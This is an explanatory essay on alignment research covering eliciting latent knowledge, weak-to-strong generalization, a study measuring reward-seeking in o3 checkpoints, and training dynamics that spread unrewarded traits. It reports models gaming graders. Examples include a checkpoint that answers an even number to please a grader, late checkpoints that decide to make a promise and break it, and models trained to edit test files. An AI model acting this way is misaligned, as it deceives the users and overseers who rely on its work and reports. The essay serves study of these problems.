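Better labels rule out only some of the reporters that say what a person would believe. Suppose a person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera in a way that fools other people, and then labels the case truthfully. That label rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks every trick a person could think of. The second reporter answers wrongly only when a plan relies on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered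 way to corrupt a memory chip. Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, and conclude that the training method still needs a bias toward the direct translator.

They look for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that a bias would usually fail.

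### When the truthful reporter is longer

The first proposal is to penalise complexity. The two reporters need roughly the following:

direct translator = a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms

human simulator = a model of how people think the world works + a method of inference + a way to read the predicted video

The direct translator looks shorter, because it needs only the concepts and not everything people believe about how they are related. But its length depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from ours, and there is no obvious limit to how much they can differ.

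Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to three simple rules. The predictor uses these rules to track every cell. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and from those counts they infer objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the human simulator needs only the object's size and typical behaviour.

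Suppose there are five kinds of object and people's model of them takes 5,000 bits. If each object is an irregular pattern in a 10-by-10 square, the five patterns take about 500 bits, so the direct translator is shorter. If each fills a 100-by-100 square, they take about 50,000 bits, so the human simulator is shorter. The predictor may still be very simple, since the three rules haven't changed.

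The human simulator may also be able to reuse part of the predictor. A predictor that has seen a lot of people probably contains a model of how they think, and a reporter that can use this model doesn't need its own. Suppose people have 10,000 concepts, each with a 30-bit definition in the predictor's terms, and a separate model of people takes a million bits. The direct translator then takes 300,000 bits, much less than a human simulator with its own model of people. But if the human simulator can use the predictor's model through a 100-bit pointer, it becomes far shorter than the direct translator.

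The direct translator is shorter, then, only if the predictor's concepts are close to ours and the reporter needs more than a few bits to get a model of people. Training a separate reporter for each question could also help, because a reporter that only has to find diamonds needs one 30-bit definition, which is shorter than the 100-bit pointer. The researcher John Wentworth has suggested that neural networks tend to learn "natural abstractions", which would make such definitions short. As with Lewis's natural properties, this would help only if the person's opinion didn't have an equally short definition.

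### Penalties for time, late variables and inconsistency

A penalty on computation time might do better, because the human simulator has to infer a person's conclusion from the video, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. However, if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even looking things up may be slow. The human simulator may be fast, since its computation time depends on how hard the training cases are for a person's model of the world, and they may not be very hard. Both reporters might fail on very hard cases, such as breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues think someone might still find training cases that give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed.

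They also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor calculates late. The predictor calculates that a robber has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show afterwards. Suppose the robber leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, while the human simulator also needs the predictor's later calculation of whether the screen will rip.

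The counterexample is a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. So a reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it.

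Another idea is to favour reporters that work with only one predictor. The direct translator would give nonsense if someone rearranged the predictor's variables, while the human simulator would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a human simulator can imitate this by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense if they have changed. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description.

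The last proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, which would make the diamond look safe whatever happens to it. There is also a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. People don't know that the memory accesses can corrupt the camera, and they think a corrupted camera and a stopped robber each have a 1% chance.

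The predicted video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who saw the diamond safe would consider tampering and a real defence equally good explanations, and would almost never accept both. Over many cases, the human simulator therefore reports each event about 25% of the time and almost never reports them together, whereas two independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports frequencies of 49% and 1%, and the two events coincide about as often as chance predicts. The unusually low rate of coincidence could therefore reveal the human simulator.

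A reporter could avoid the penalty by predicting which patterns would look suspicious and adjusting its answers. This requires information about where people's beliefs are wrong, but it may not require the whole predictor. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of people's model, a model only twice the size of people's might identify enough of their errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still work. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a solution exists for the worst case.

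One entry in the center's later contest for new ideas, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards a reporter for answering differently about two worlds that look identical on camera, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond. A human simulator that uses only the video can't do this. But a reporter could earn the reward by letting any hidden difference affect its answers, even one unrelated to the diamond.

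All of this assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. If people confidently mislabel some cases, the human simulator can reproduce the mistakes and the direct translator can't. A bias toward the direct translator can then offset only a limited number of mistakes. If the bias gives it a 1,000-bit advantage and each mistake reduces that advantage by 10 bits, a hundred mistakes cancel it, however many correct labels there are.

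### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the labels do contain mistakes. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The large model could learn the task itself or learn to predict the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.

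They measured the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
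|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each a little larger than its teacher |
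| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the replies without labels: about 10 to 20 points more |

The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but they also copied some mistakes. A student that always answered correctly would agree with a 60% accurate teacher 60% of the time. In many cases, the actual students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

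With the term that encouraged confident answers, a student could keep its own answer when the label contradicted it, and it copied fewer mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit, at least with limited data. When they tried artificial teachers with different kinds of errors, the students generalised better if the errors were harder to imitate.

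The results are less reassuring about human teachers. A large model has had little reason to learn what a small model gets wrong, so the "teacher simulator" is probably long. But it has read an enormous amount about what people believe, so the human simulator may be short. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may therefore make the problem look easier than it will be. Their results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, and they don't know why.

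Training a model on a weak teacher's labels can also make the truth easier to find inside it, even though some of its answers are still wrong. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, on correct answers. The probe's accuracy averaged 72% on the original large models and 78% after those models had learned from a weak teacher's labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

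A high performance gap recovered (PGR) on one task may not carry over to other settings. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods on two small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then raised it to 0.97 in five more days. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production.

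### Errors that are easy to learn

A student can outperform its teacher without having any concept of truth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this in linear regression, with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher, uses the same learning rule and trains until it fits every label. The student can still do better because it has too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, so it doesn't learn some of the teacher's errors.

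Whether a student learns its teacher's errors depends on the kind of error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), also about linear regression, finds that a student can filter out its teacher's random noise but inherits the gaps in what the teacher can represent, which limit how well the student can do. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds that the weak model limits the strong one, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. A person's false belief about the diamond is more like a gap than like noise, because everyone who watches the same video makes the same mistake.

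Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They suggest that a simplicity bias could help a model ignore scattered mistakes when it already has a strong concept of the right answer. But the same bias would favour a mistake that follows a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", if the rule explains a lot of the feedback.

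One experiment tested this on simple additions, where a model had to judge whether a user's answer was right and earned reward for agreeing even with some wrong answers. Ordinary training left the model at 51.5% accuracy, slightly below where it started. Other models trained with a label in each prompt that described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the label later described a strict evaluator, of a kind that never appeared in training, their accuracy averaged 73.8%. Only six of the nine runs responded strongly to the label. The original model also agreed too readily before training, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward created the habit.

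One way to avoid a supervisor's mistakes is to train without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. Examples with these labels worked much better in prompts than examples whose labels were equally accurate but had random errors. The labels the method found may therefore have matched a concept the model already had.

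In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show that this concept needn't be truth. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that, like the reporter, learn from easy questions and apply the result to hard ones. The models had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

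In another test, the models judged political statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from every method except one type of ensemble matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent to the model. They didn't test training on a weak teacher's labels, but they note that some methods for such training use similar confidence terms. These terms might strengthen the human simulator if a person's opinion were the more prominent feature.

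Even when a model represents the truth clearly, its answers may not use it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines statements that contain a negation, such as "Paris is not in France". A probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly, both before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Several pretrained models still gave answers that didn't use this information, and training on example answers corrected them. One set of training data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, most of them about facts. If the people or programs that supplied those answers knew the facts, we would expect this correction from either a direct translator or a human simulator.

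## OpenAI's o3 and Olmo 3: does reinforcement learning turn models toward their grader?

A language model trained with an automated grader could earn reward by doing what users want, or by working out what the grader checks and doing that. The two strategies look the same whenever the grader scores the work correctly, just as the two reporters looked the same when people labelled only the cases they understood.

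*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

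Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it internally represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader may be the process that scores the model in training or in a test, or a monitor that watches it in use. The grader's score is the signal, and what users or developers want is the measured quantity, so a strong reward-seeker acts on a proximal model. The kind of agent Turner described, which reliably earns reward without representing the grader, doesn't count as a reward-seeker.

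Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. The boat that circled a lagoon was hacking its reward, although it had no concept of a grader. A model that could pass its unit tests by hard-coding the answers, but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, thinks current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. He expects such models to behave well under oversight and badly once they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool.

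Some models write about their graders in their reasoning. In one test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

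Højmark and colleagues don't consider this reasoning a reliable measure. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. They ask instead whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers fine-tune each copy, which means training it a little further, on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents describe a world in which OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while users prefer explicit for-loops. The other copy gets the reverse. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers compare how often each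 one uses comprehensions:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, user prefers the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, user prefers f)

where f is the feature in question, in this case comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

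Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), instead of rates when they average over several features. A feature that already appears in 90% of programs can gain at most 10 percentage points, which would hide a strong effect. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11.

Fine-tuning on documents gives the model a belief about the grader's preference as background knowledge, with nothing in the prompt to arouse suspicion. Stating the preference in the prompt would be far easier, but the model may not believe it, because the preferences are false and often absurd, such as a decree on for-loops from OpenAI's leadership. A capable model may also recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice, so its behaviour looked like loyalty to users even though its reasoning was reward-seeking.

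The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because a model might imitate such an example. Each set contains about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. Each copy trains on two sets, one for the grader and one for the opposing authority.

The opposing authority is needed because of a problem that Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. Suppose a model learns only that the grader likes comprehensions, and starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account on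 OpenAI's blog, adds that the documents might just make comprehensions come to mind more easily. If the documents also say that users have the opposite preference, neither explanation predicts that the model will side with the grader.

The researchers repeated this with two other features that have no right answer, the choice of single or double quotation marks and how a program handles errors. The four authorities they used were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation that should matter little to a coding model.

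### Models whose aims the researchers knew

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose preferences they had chosen, to check that it didn't always point to the grader. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

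On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had the weakest effect there. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did move the gaps toward users. Even so, the result means that the sign of a gap is less reliable than a change in it.

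A harder check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general about satisfying graders than how to edit those files.

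### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the coding tasks from the earlier checks, and ten put the model in an ethically awkward position, such as deciding whether to disable a monitor. In all 14, they measured only the style of the code.

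The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 evaluations rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. It was smaller on two of the other evaluations, and for some pairs of authorities the change was uncertain or slightly negative.

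Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The flat results for the other authorities count only partly against this, because a model that favored the grader from the start and was indifferent among the rest would show the same pattern if it just became better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

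They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. In the test, a model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

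| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In the second column, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished, so a model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. The difference between the checkpoints also appeared in a second test, where a model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

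Some evidence from other companies' models doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A model can be aware of a grader without putting the grader's preferences first, but the Fable 5 result suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

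### What a gap leaves uncertain

Even without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made the model more honest, whichever authority was supposed to value them. The difference between two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate.

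Reward-seeking may also depend on the setting. A model might think about graders when coding in an environment like those it trained in, and rely on other habits in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs, and most of their inputs were short programming tasks. They are most interested in reward-seeking on long projects such as automated AI research. The implanted beliefs may be less useful there, because models recalled them less reliably in complex environments.

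Researchers also can't tell from the gap why a model cares about the grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Both will follow the grader's preferences while a grader is present. Their behavior would differ once the grader lost its power over them, because the second model would then have no reason to keep satisfying it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look for situations in which approval conflicts with the suspected further goal.

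The word "grader" can also refer to several links in the causal chain. A model could be thinking about what the scoring program checks, what will change its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. The documents were about what the scoring program rewards. The experiment therefore places o3's concern further along the chain than users' wishes, but it gives no reason to think that o3 would have preferred to alter the number in memory, as Cohen's agent might.

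All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models. A second run would be especially valuable because the researchers had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the method worked. They warn that if a new model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model wasn't seeking reward or the method had failed.

### Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on December 4, 2026, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data and its checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji did the work during a course on AI safety and released the documents, code and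 outputs.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the Olmo models have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but o3 was one of the most capable models of its time. A smaller model may have a vaguer concept of its own grader or fail to connect a document about graders with the program it is writing.

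Olmo's reinforcement learning may also have been too limited to produce the effect. The earliest of the four o3 checkpoints showed only a modest difference in the honesty tests, so a model that stopped training at a comparable point might show hardly any. Ai2 later trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for o3. Applying the method to both Olmo versions would show whether more training of the same kind creates a gap.

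Sample size matters too. The o3 trend is based on 144 fine-tuned models, with about 1,800 outputs used to calculate each evaluation's gap for each pair of authorities at each checkpoint. A course project would struggle to match that scale, and a modest effect is easy to miss in a smaller sample. But a difference as large as 87% against 9% would be hard to miss even with a few dozen outputs, so if Olmo was as sensitive to its grader as the late o3 checkpoint, a small sample alone can't explain the Olmo result.

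The fine-tuning also differed in that vigji trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, whereas OpenAI adjusted all of o3's weights. This difference probably isn't decisive, since the experiments on gpt-oss-120b also used adapters and found large gaps.

Olmo 3 may also not be a reward-seeker, perhaps because it had less to gain from thinking about its graders. There is some evidence that this isn't a fixed trait of Olmo models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo that was fine-tuned on synthetic documents, then learned to hack its reward in a different training setup and became one of the most misaligned models in that study. Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, but Redwood's models suggest that the two can develop together.

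Together, the experiments make it likely that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3, but they give no reason to assume it does so in every model. The size of the effect probably depends on what behavior the training rewards and what the model was like beforehand.

### How training spreads a trait nobody rewarded

No grader in these experiments gave points for thinking about graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such a trait can spread anyway. They treat a model's possible answers to a prompt as a population, in which training makes some answers more probable and others less so. From this they recover the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its general form, the equation is

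change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w + average(w × Δz) / average w

Here z is the amount of the trait in an individual and w is the individual's fitness, or number of offspring. The first term measures selection through the covariance Cov(w, z), which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring, so the second term covers changes in the trait as individuals pass it on.

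For a language model, we can let w be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The factors average 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. A particular string of text either mentions the grader or doesn't, and training can't alter that, so Δz is zero and only selection remains:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a coding problem mention the grader. Of these, 70% pass the tests, compared with 45% of the others, so half of all answers pass. An update multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.1 and of each failing answer by 0.9. The average factor for answers that mention the grader is 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 1.04, so their share rises from 20% to 20.8%. If both kinds of answer passed equally often, the share would stay at 20%.

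The calculation doesn't depend on why answers that mention the grader do better. Thinking about the grader may help, or the model may mention graders mostly when it reasons at length, and only the length helps. The trait spreads either way, which is why Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested the equation on language models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they measured by sampling answers.

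### Strategies that work everywhere

The Price equation describes a single update, but it doesn't show whether thinking about the grader will become dominant over thousands of updates. A model could instead learn a separate skill for each kind of task and never think about graders. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to work out when reward-seeking would dominate these separate skills.

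Suppose that in some training environment the model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of R₁, and ordinary attempts earn R₀. In the simplest case, training adjusts the log-odds of p directly. With REINFORCE, an attempt that considers the grader occurs with probability p and pushes the log-odds up by (1 − p) × R₁, while an ordinary attempt occurs with probability 1 − p and pushes them down by p × R₀. On average, the log-odds change by

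step size × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

The last factor is the skill gap. If it is positive, reward-seeking grows, but slowly while p is small, because training can't reinforce a line of reasoning that the model hardly ever tries.

Both kinds of attempt also improve with practice, and by assumption either could eventually earn full reward. Once ordinary attempts do as well as reward-seeking ones, the gap is zero and reward-seeking stops growing. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and ordinary skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves much faster than ordinary skill.

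Training on more environments strengthens the habits that carry over between them. Learning to satisfy the grader on one coding task may make the model more likely to consider the grader on a maths problem, while a trick for sorting lists probably won't help there. Suppose each environment passes a tenth of its push toward reward-seeking to every other environment. With N environments, the push in each is then 1 + 0.1 × (N − 1) times what it would be alone. Suppose also that in a single environment, reward-seeking wins only if it appears in at least about 1 in 100 attempts at the start. While the starting rate is small, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times the push, so we can estimate how many environments it needs.

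| Initial share of attempts that consider the grader | Environments needed if ordinary skills don't transfer | Environments needed if ordinary skills transfer a tenth as well as reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 500 | 41 | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | No number is enough |
| 1 in 10,000 | 991 | No number is enough |

In the middle column, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the number of environments about elevenfold, from 91 to 991, and the ratio for each further tenfold step gets closer to ten. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its own version, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. The last column shows how much depends on the transfer of ordinary skills. Those skills also improve faster as environments are added, which closes the skill gap sooner and limits how much variety can favor reward-seeking.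 If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, extra environments would make no difference in this simple case.

*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ in their skill gaps and learning speeds, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking still increased with the variety of environments, provided that it had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than ordinary skills. Nobody has yet measured those two conditions in a real training run. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that progress at the task itself doesn't help attempts that consider the grader. Dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A reader of the essay noted that the difficulty of learning skills could help or hurt reward-seeking. One general strategy may be easier to learn than hundreds of local ones. But if thinking about the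 grader works only for a model that has already learned each local skill, it is one more thing to learn.

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and verified it on several models and training pipelines. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want such measurements to provide a common basis for testing them.

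Variety could favour a general strategy even if the total amount of training stayed the same. Suppose a company trains a model for 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, a skill that is useful only there and a general strategy each get 1,000 updates' worth of practice. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets only 10. Suppose an update in one environment gives the general strategy a tenth as much practice for each of the others. In any one environment, the strategy then gets 10 updates' worth of practice directly and another 99 from the other environments, almost eleven times as much as the local skill.

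This might help explain the results for o3 and Olmo, if o3 trained on a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3.1 would provide a partial test, because Ai2 made it by running more passes over the same training data, which added computation but not variety. If variety is what matters, the extra 21 days of training should have increased reward-seeking much less than the same computation spent on new kinds of task would have.

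### The user's wishes transfer too

Doing what the user intends is also a strategy that works in every environment. Another reader of *Physics of RL* noted that careful arithmetic is too. A bias toward whatever transfers explains why a model might learn a general strategy instead of many tricks that each work in one environment, but it doesn't explain why that strategy would be about the grader.

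The same equation applies to these two strategies. Let R₁ be the average reward for trying to satisfy the grader and R₀ the average reward for trying to do what the user wants. If the grader always rewards exactly what the user wants, and the model understands the grader and the user equally well, then R₁ − R₀ is zero. The update then has no systematic effect on the odds between the two strategies, much as the thousand temperature readings did not change the odds between the room and the sensor.

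If the model can exploit the grader's mistakes on 2% of tasks, the reward-seeking strategy earns up to 0.02 more reward than doing what users want. This advantage is small, but unlike a gap in ordinary skill, it can't be closed through practice. A model that does what users want would have to start exploiting the mistakes too. Redwood's models trained in an extreme version of this situation, where editing the test files was enough to earn the reward.

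The difference can also be negative, because a model that speculates about hidden checks will sometimes guess wrong and lose reward it would have earned by just doing the task. If training also penalises long reasoning, thinking about the grader also lowers its reward. Accurate graders and clear instructions therefore remove much of the advantage of reward-seeking, but they don't necessarily make it a disadvantage. The CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin once a few training levels put it in other places, because heading right no longer earned the reward in those levels. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail against a competent reward-seeker, which works out what the grader rewards in each new case and earns the reward there too.

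When the two strategies earn nearly the same reward, the outcome depends heavily on which one the model tends to try first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training can reinforce only the motivations that a model explores. An early lead can then grow, which the research group Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its own toy model. The factor p × (1 − p) contributes to this because a strategy that the model almost never tries gets almost no reinforcement, even when it would earn more reward. A model that usually starts by working out what the user wants may therefore go through a long training run without discovering that its grader is easy to fool.

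## Changing the training prompt: how pretrained concepts shape what reward teaches

Before a language model receives its first reward, it has learned to predict a vast amount of human text. In that text, people often describe things as honest, helpful or correct, and expect the same words to fit new cases. Goodman would have called such predicates entrenched. If a model inherits this entrenchment, its existing concepts should influence what it learns from later training. Researchers can test this by changing only the training prompts and keeping the answers the same.

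### Asking for behaviour that nobody wants

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths questions in capitalised Spanish. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. The researchers then trained a fresh copy on the same questions and answers, but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every question. When they tested this copy without the sentence, it answered in English but still often used capitals. Another copy, trained with a sentence about capitals, answered in Spanish without capitals in the same test.

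The same method also reduces more serious side effects. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that describing the model as a malicious assistant in the training prompts greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. The models still learned to write insecure code.

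In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on cheating. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less when later tested without that request. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training, although every program it had trained on hard-coded the answer. They think the model still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

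These experiments used fixed example answers and no reward. Reinforcement learning also makes certain answers more probable, but with the important difference that the model produces those answers itself.

### What the instruction changes

Suppose a model gives odds of 99 to 1 to the hypothesis "do what people ask" over the hypothesis "do whatever passes the test". It then trains on a program that hard-codes the test's answer. If the prompt asked for a working program, the first hypothesis might give this program a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.9. One such example cuts the odds to about 1 to 1, and another makes them 82 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis. If the prompt asked for a program that only passes the visible test, both hypotheses give this program a probability of 0.9, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many such examples follow.

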